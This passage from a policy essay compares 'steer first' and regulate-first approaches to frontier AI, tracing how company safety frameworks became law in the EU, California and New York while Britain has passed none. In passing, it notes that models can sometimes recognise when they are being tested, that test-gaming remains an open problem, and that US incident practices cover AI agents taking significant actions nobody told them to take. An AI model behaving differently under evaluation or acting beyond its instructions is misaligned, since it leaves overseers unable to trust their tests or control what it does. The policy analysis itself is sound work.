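The Trump administration gives two main reasons for preferring promotion to mandates. According to the AI Action Plan, AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and the United States is in an AI race that it must win. In an executive order of December 2025, Trump added that a patchwork of state laws makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The order can't generally override state AI laws without an act of Congress, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

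The plan leaves room for later regulation. It recommends improving how AI systems are evaluated and, over time, having regulators explore using those evaluations when they apply existing law. That is close to Arbel's position, but the White House has set no date or test for deciding when the "early stage" is over.

The administration kept to voluntary measures even after the break-ins of 2026. Neither the White House Accord nor the federal incident practices of October have legal force. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes the incident practices as covering cases where an AI agent takes significant actions it was not told to take.

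### Duties that nobody could check

Reuel and colleagues provide the best evidence for the claim that research must come first. They compared European, American and Chinese AI policies with the technology available in 2024 and found several duties that authorities could not reliably check.

| Duty | What was missing in 2024 | What has changed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the government about large training runs | Any method to verify whether someone is training a large model | Cloud providers can tell training from ordinary use, but governments still rely mainly on what companies report |
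| Test models for dangerous abilities | Tests for many risks, and confidence in the tests that existed | Government institutes test models before release, but models can sometimes recognise a test |
| Protect model weights | Dependable ways to prevent or trace leaks | Article 55 requires adequate security, but outsiders can confirm little of it |
| Tell people how a model used their data | Ways to trace data without access to the model | The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data |

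Progress on the items in the first two rows has been slow. One idea in 2024 was to build chips that report or limit the calculations they perform. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister was still talking about nurturing the technology for such checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* calls it a "nascent field". DARPA's AI Forge programme lists tests that a model can't game among its open research problems.

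Legislators regulated anyway, with mixed results. The EU lacked the tool it needed for training data, so it required companies to publish a summary instead, and the Commission can at least see who hasn't published one. Substituting a different duty works less well for dangerous abilities, because a company can run a poor test, report the result honestly and still release a dangerous model.

Technical standards have also arrived late. The EU approved the AI Act in May 2024 but did not publish a reference to the first harmonised standard under it until 14 October 2026. That standard covers quality management for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and doesn't specify how a frontier developer should test a model for deception. The Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk duties partly because the standards weren't ready. In that case at least, supporters of steering first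 were right that rules would have to wait for the technical work.

### How voluntary frameworks became law

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and other developers promised to write their own at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Governments then began to require them:

| Place | Text agreed | Months after Seoul | Authorities could enforce it from | Months after Seoul |
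|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (Code of Practice) | July 2025 | 14 | August 2026 | 26 |
| California (SB 53) | September 2025 | 16 | January 2026 | 19 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 19 and 22 | January 2027 | 31 |
| Britain | Nothing yet | More than 30 | – | – |

This is fast for legislation, and the voluntary stage probably helped. Companies had already written the documents, so the new duties added little work, and legislators could copy an existing format.

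The laws kept the basic structure of the frameworks, which list dangerous abilities, tests for them and planned safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies under the EU Code also define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might reach it.

Some of the Seoul promises became weaker or disappeared. The EU Code keeps a similar promise to hold back a model that is too risky, but neither American state sets a limit on risk or requires companies to set one that a regulator must approve. None of these laws includes the promise to "prioritize research", which was too vague to enforce.

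The European case also only partly fits "steer first", because the EU created a broad duty to assess and reduce risk before settling the details. Governments approved the AI Act, which contains that duty, in the same month as the Seoul summit. Companies' voluntary frameworks then supplied much of the detail for the Code.

China began with rules too. In August 2023 it required public chatbots to pass a security assessment, and by April 2025 it had a detailed national standard for those assessments. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, after the binding rules. But the rules mostly concern content and security, and Zhang and colleagues are still asking Chinese regulators to require frameworks for catastrophic risk. A government can evidently regulate one kind of risk early while only steering on another.

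### Britain's missing bill

In 2024, the British government was drafting an AI bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) relays press reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding, as California and New York later did, and put the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, at arm's length from ministers. The paper, written with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, supported the idea but cautioned that some commitments would be hard to turn into legal requirements and advised the government not to rush.

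The government's bill had not appeared by September 2026, and the department responsible for it no longer exists. In early October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that he had announced no new powers, timetable or duties on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

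A week later, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. A developer might fall within the law if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

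On either reading, the clause is about cyber risk and wouldn't make the Seoul commitments binding. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the other half of the old plan, statutory powers for the renamed AI Security Institute, survives in amendments from Lord Tarassenko. On 18 November, MPs reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reports and of legal powers to access models or halt deployment.

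Prime Minister Andy Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). On 30 November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Its aims include quick incident reports and independent checks on developers. For now he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

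In the meantime, Britain's autumn Budget included more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. This makes Britain the closest thing to a test of steering first. The research side has worked fairly well. The AI Security Institute finds real weaknesses in models, and its briefing on the growing risks seems to have influenced Burnham. But the institute's access to models depends on goodwill. Earlier this year the Trump administration blocked foreign testing bodies from examining the newest American models, though the institute had resumed its tests by October.

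The Tony Blair Institute had argued against making the British institute a regulator because companies might stop trusting it. That trust didn't help when the American government was the obstacle. A British law might not have helped either, since the two governments would have given the companies conflicting orders.

### Where the two sides really disagree

Much of the dispute depends on how long the danger will last. Suppose a weak rule available today would prevent 20 per cent of severe harm, and two years of research would lead to a rule that prevents 50 per cent. Suppose also that the risk is the same every year. The table shows how much harm each plan would prevent, where 1 is the harm expected in one year without any rule:

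| Plan | Danger lasts three years | Danger lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| Weak rule now, never revised | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| No rule for two years, then the better one | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weak rule now, replaced after two years | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Waiting is better than passing a weak rule and never revising it only if the danger lasts more than about three years and four months. Passing a weak rule and later replacing it is better than either, provided legislators do replace it. The example leaves out the burden of complying with the weak rule, which might be large if the rule delayed useful models.

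The first unknown is how soon severe harm could come, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that no past data exist to calibrate such predictions. But some dangers look closer than others. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. If that is right, two years of research before any rules on hacking would be too long. The case for waiting is stronger for risks that depend on much more capable systems.

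People also disagree about how quickly governments can revise a rule. The AI Security Institute points out in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that methods that work for today's models may not work for later ones, so a rule that names a method could go out of date. The Tony Blair Institute proposes keeping thresholds and test methods out of statutes and letting expert bodies update them. This is faster, but it gives legislators less control. Smith complains that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine the British clause. Lord Holmes, who has proposed 48 amendments to the same bill, worries about how much power it gives ministers.

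The last disagreement is whether a steer makes a later law more likely. In the example above, if the danger lasts five years, waiting is worthwhile only if the better law has at least a two-thirds chance of passing. Arbel says incentives "foreclose nothing". He cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry created after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The institute spread safety practices before regulators adopted them. But the industry already had a federal regulator that could shut down a reactor, so the example shows voluntary work succeeding alongside rules. Casper and colleagues expect companies to use unfinished research as a reason for delay, and Fox expects companies to be harder to regulate the longer governments wait.

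The safety frameworks are the best evidence for Arbel's argument, because a voluntary practice became law in three places in less than two years. The strongest counterexample is Britain, which had the same commitments and a better research institute than any of those places but still has no such law. Britain's dependence on American models may explain the lack of a law better than the government's steer does.
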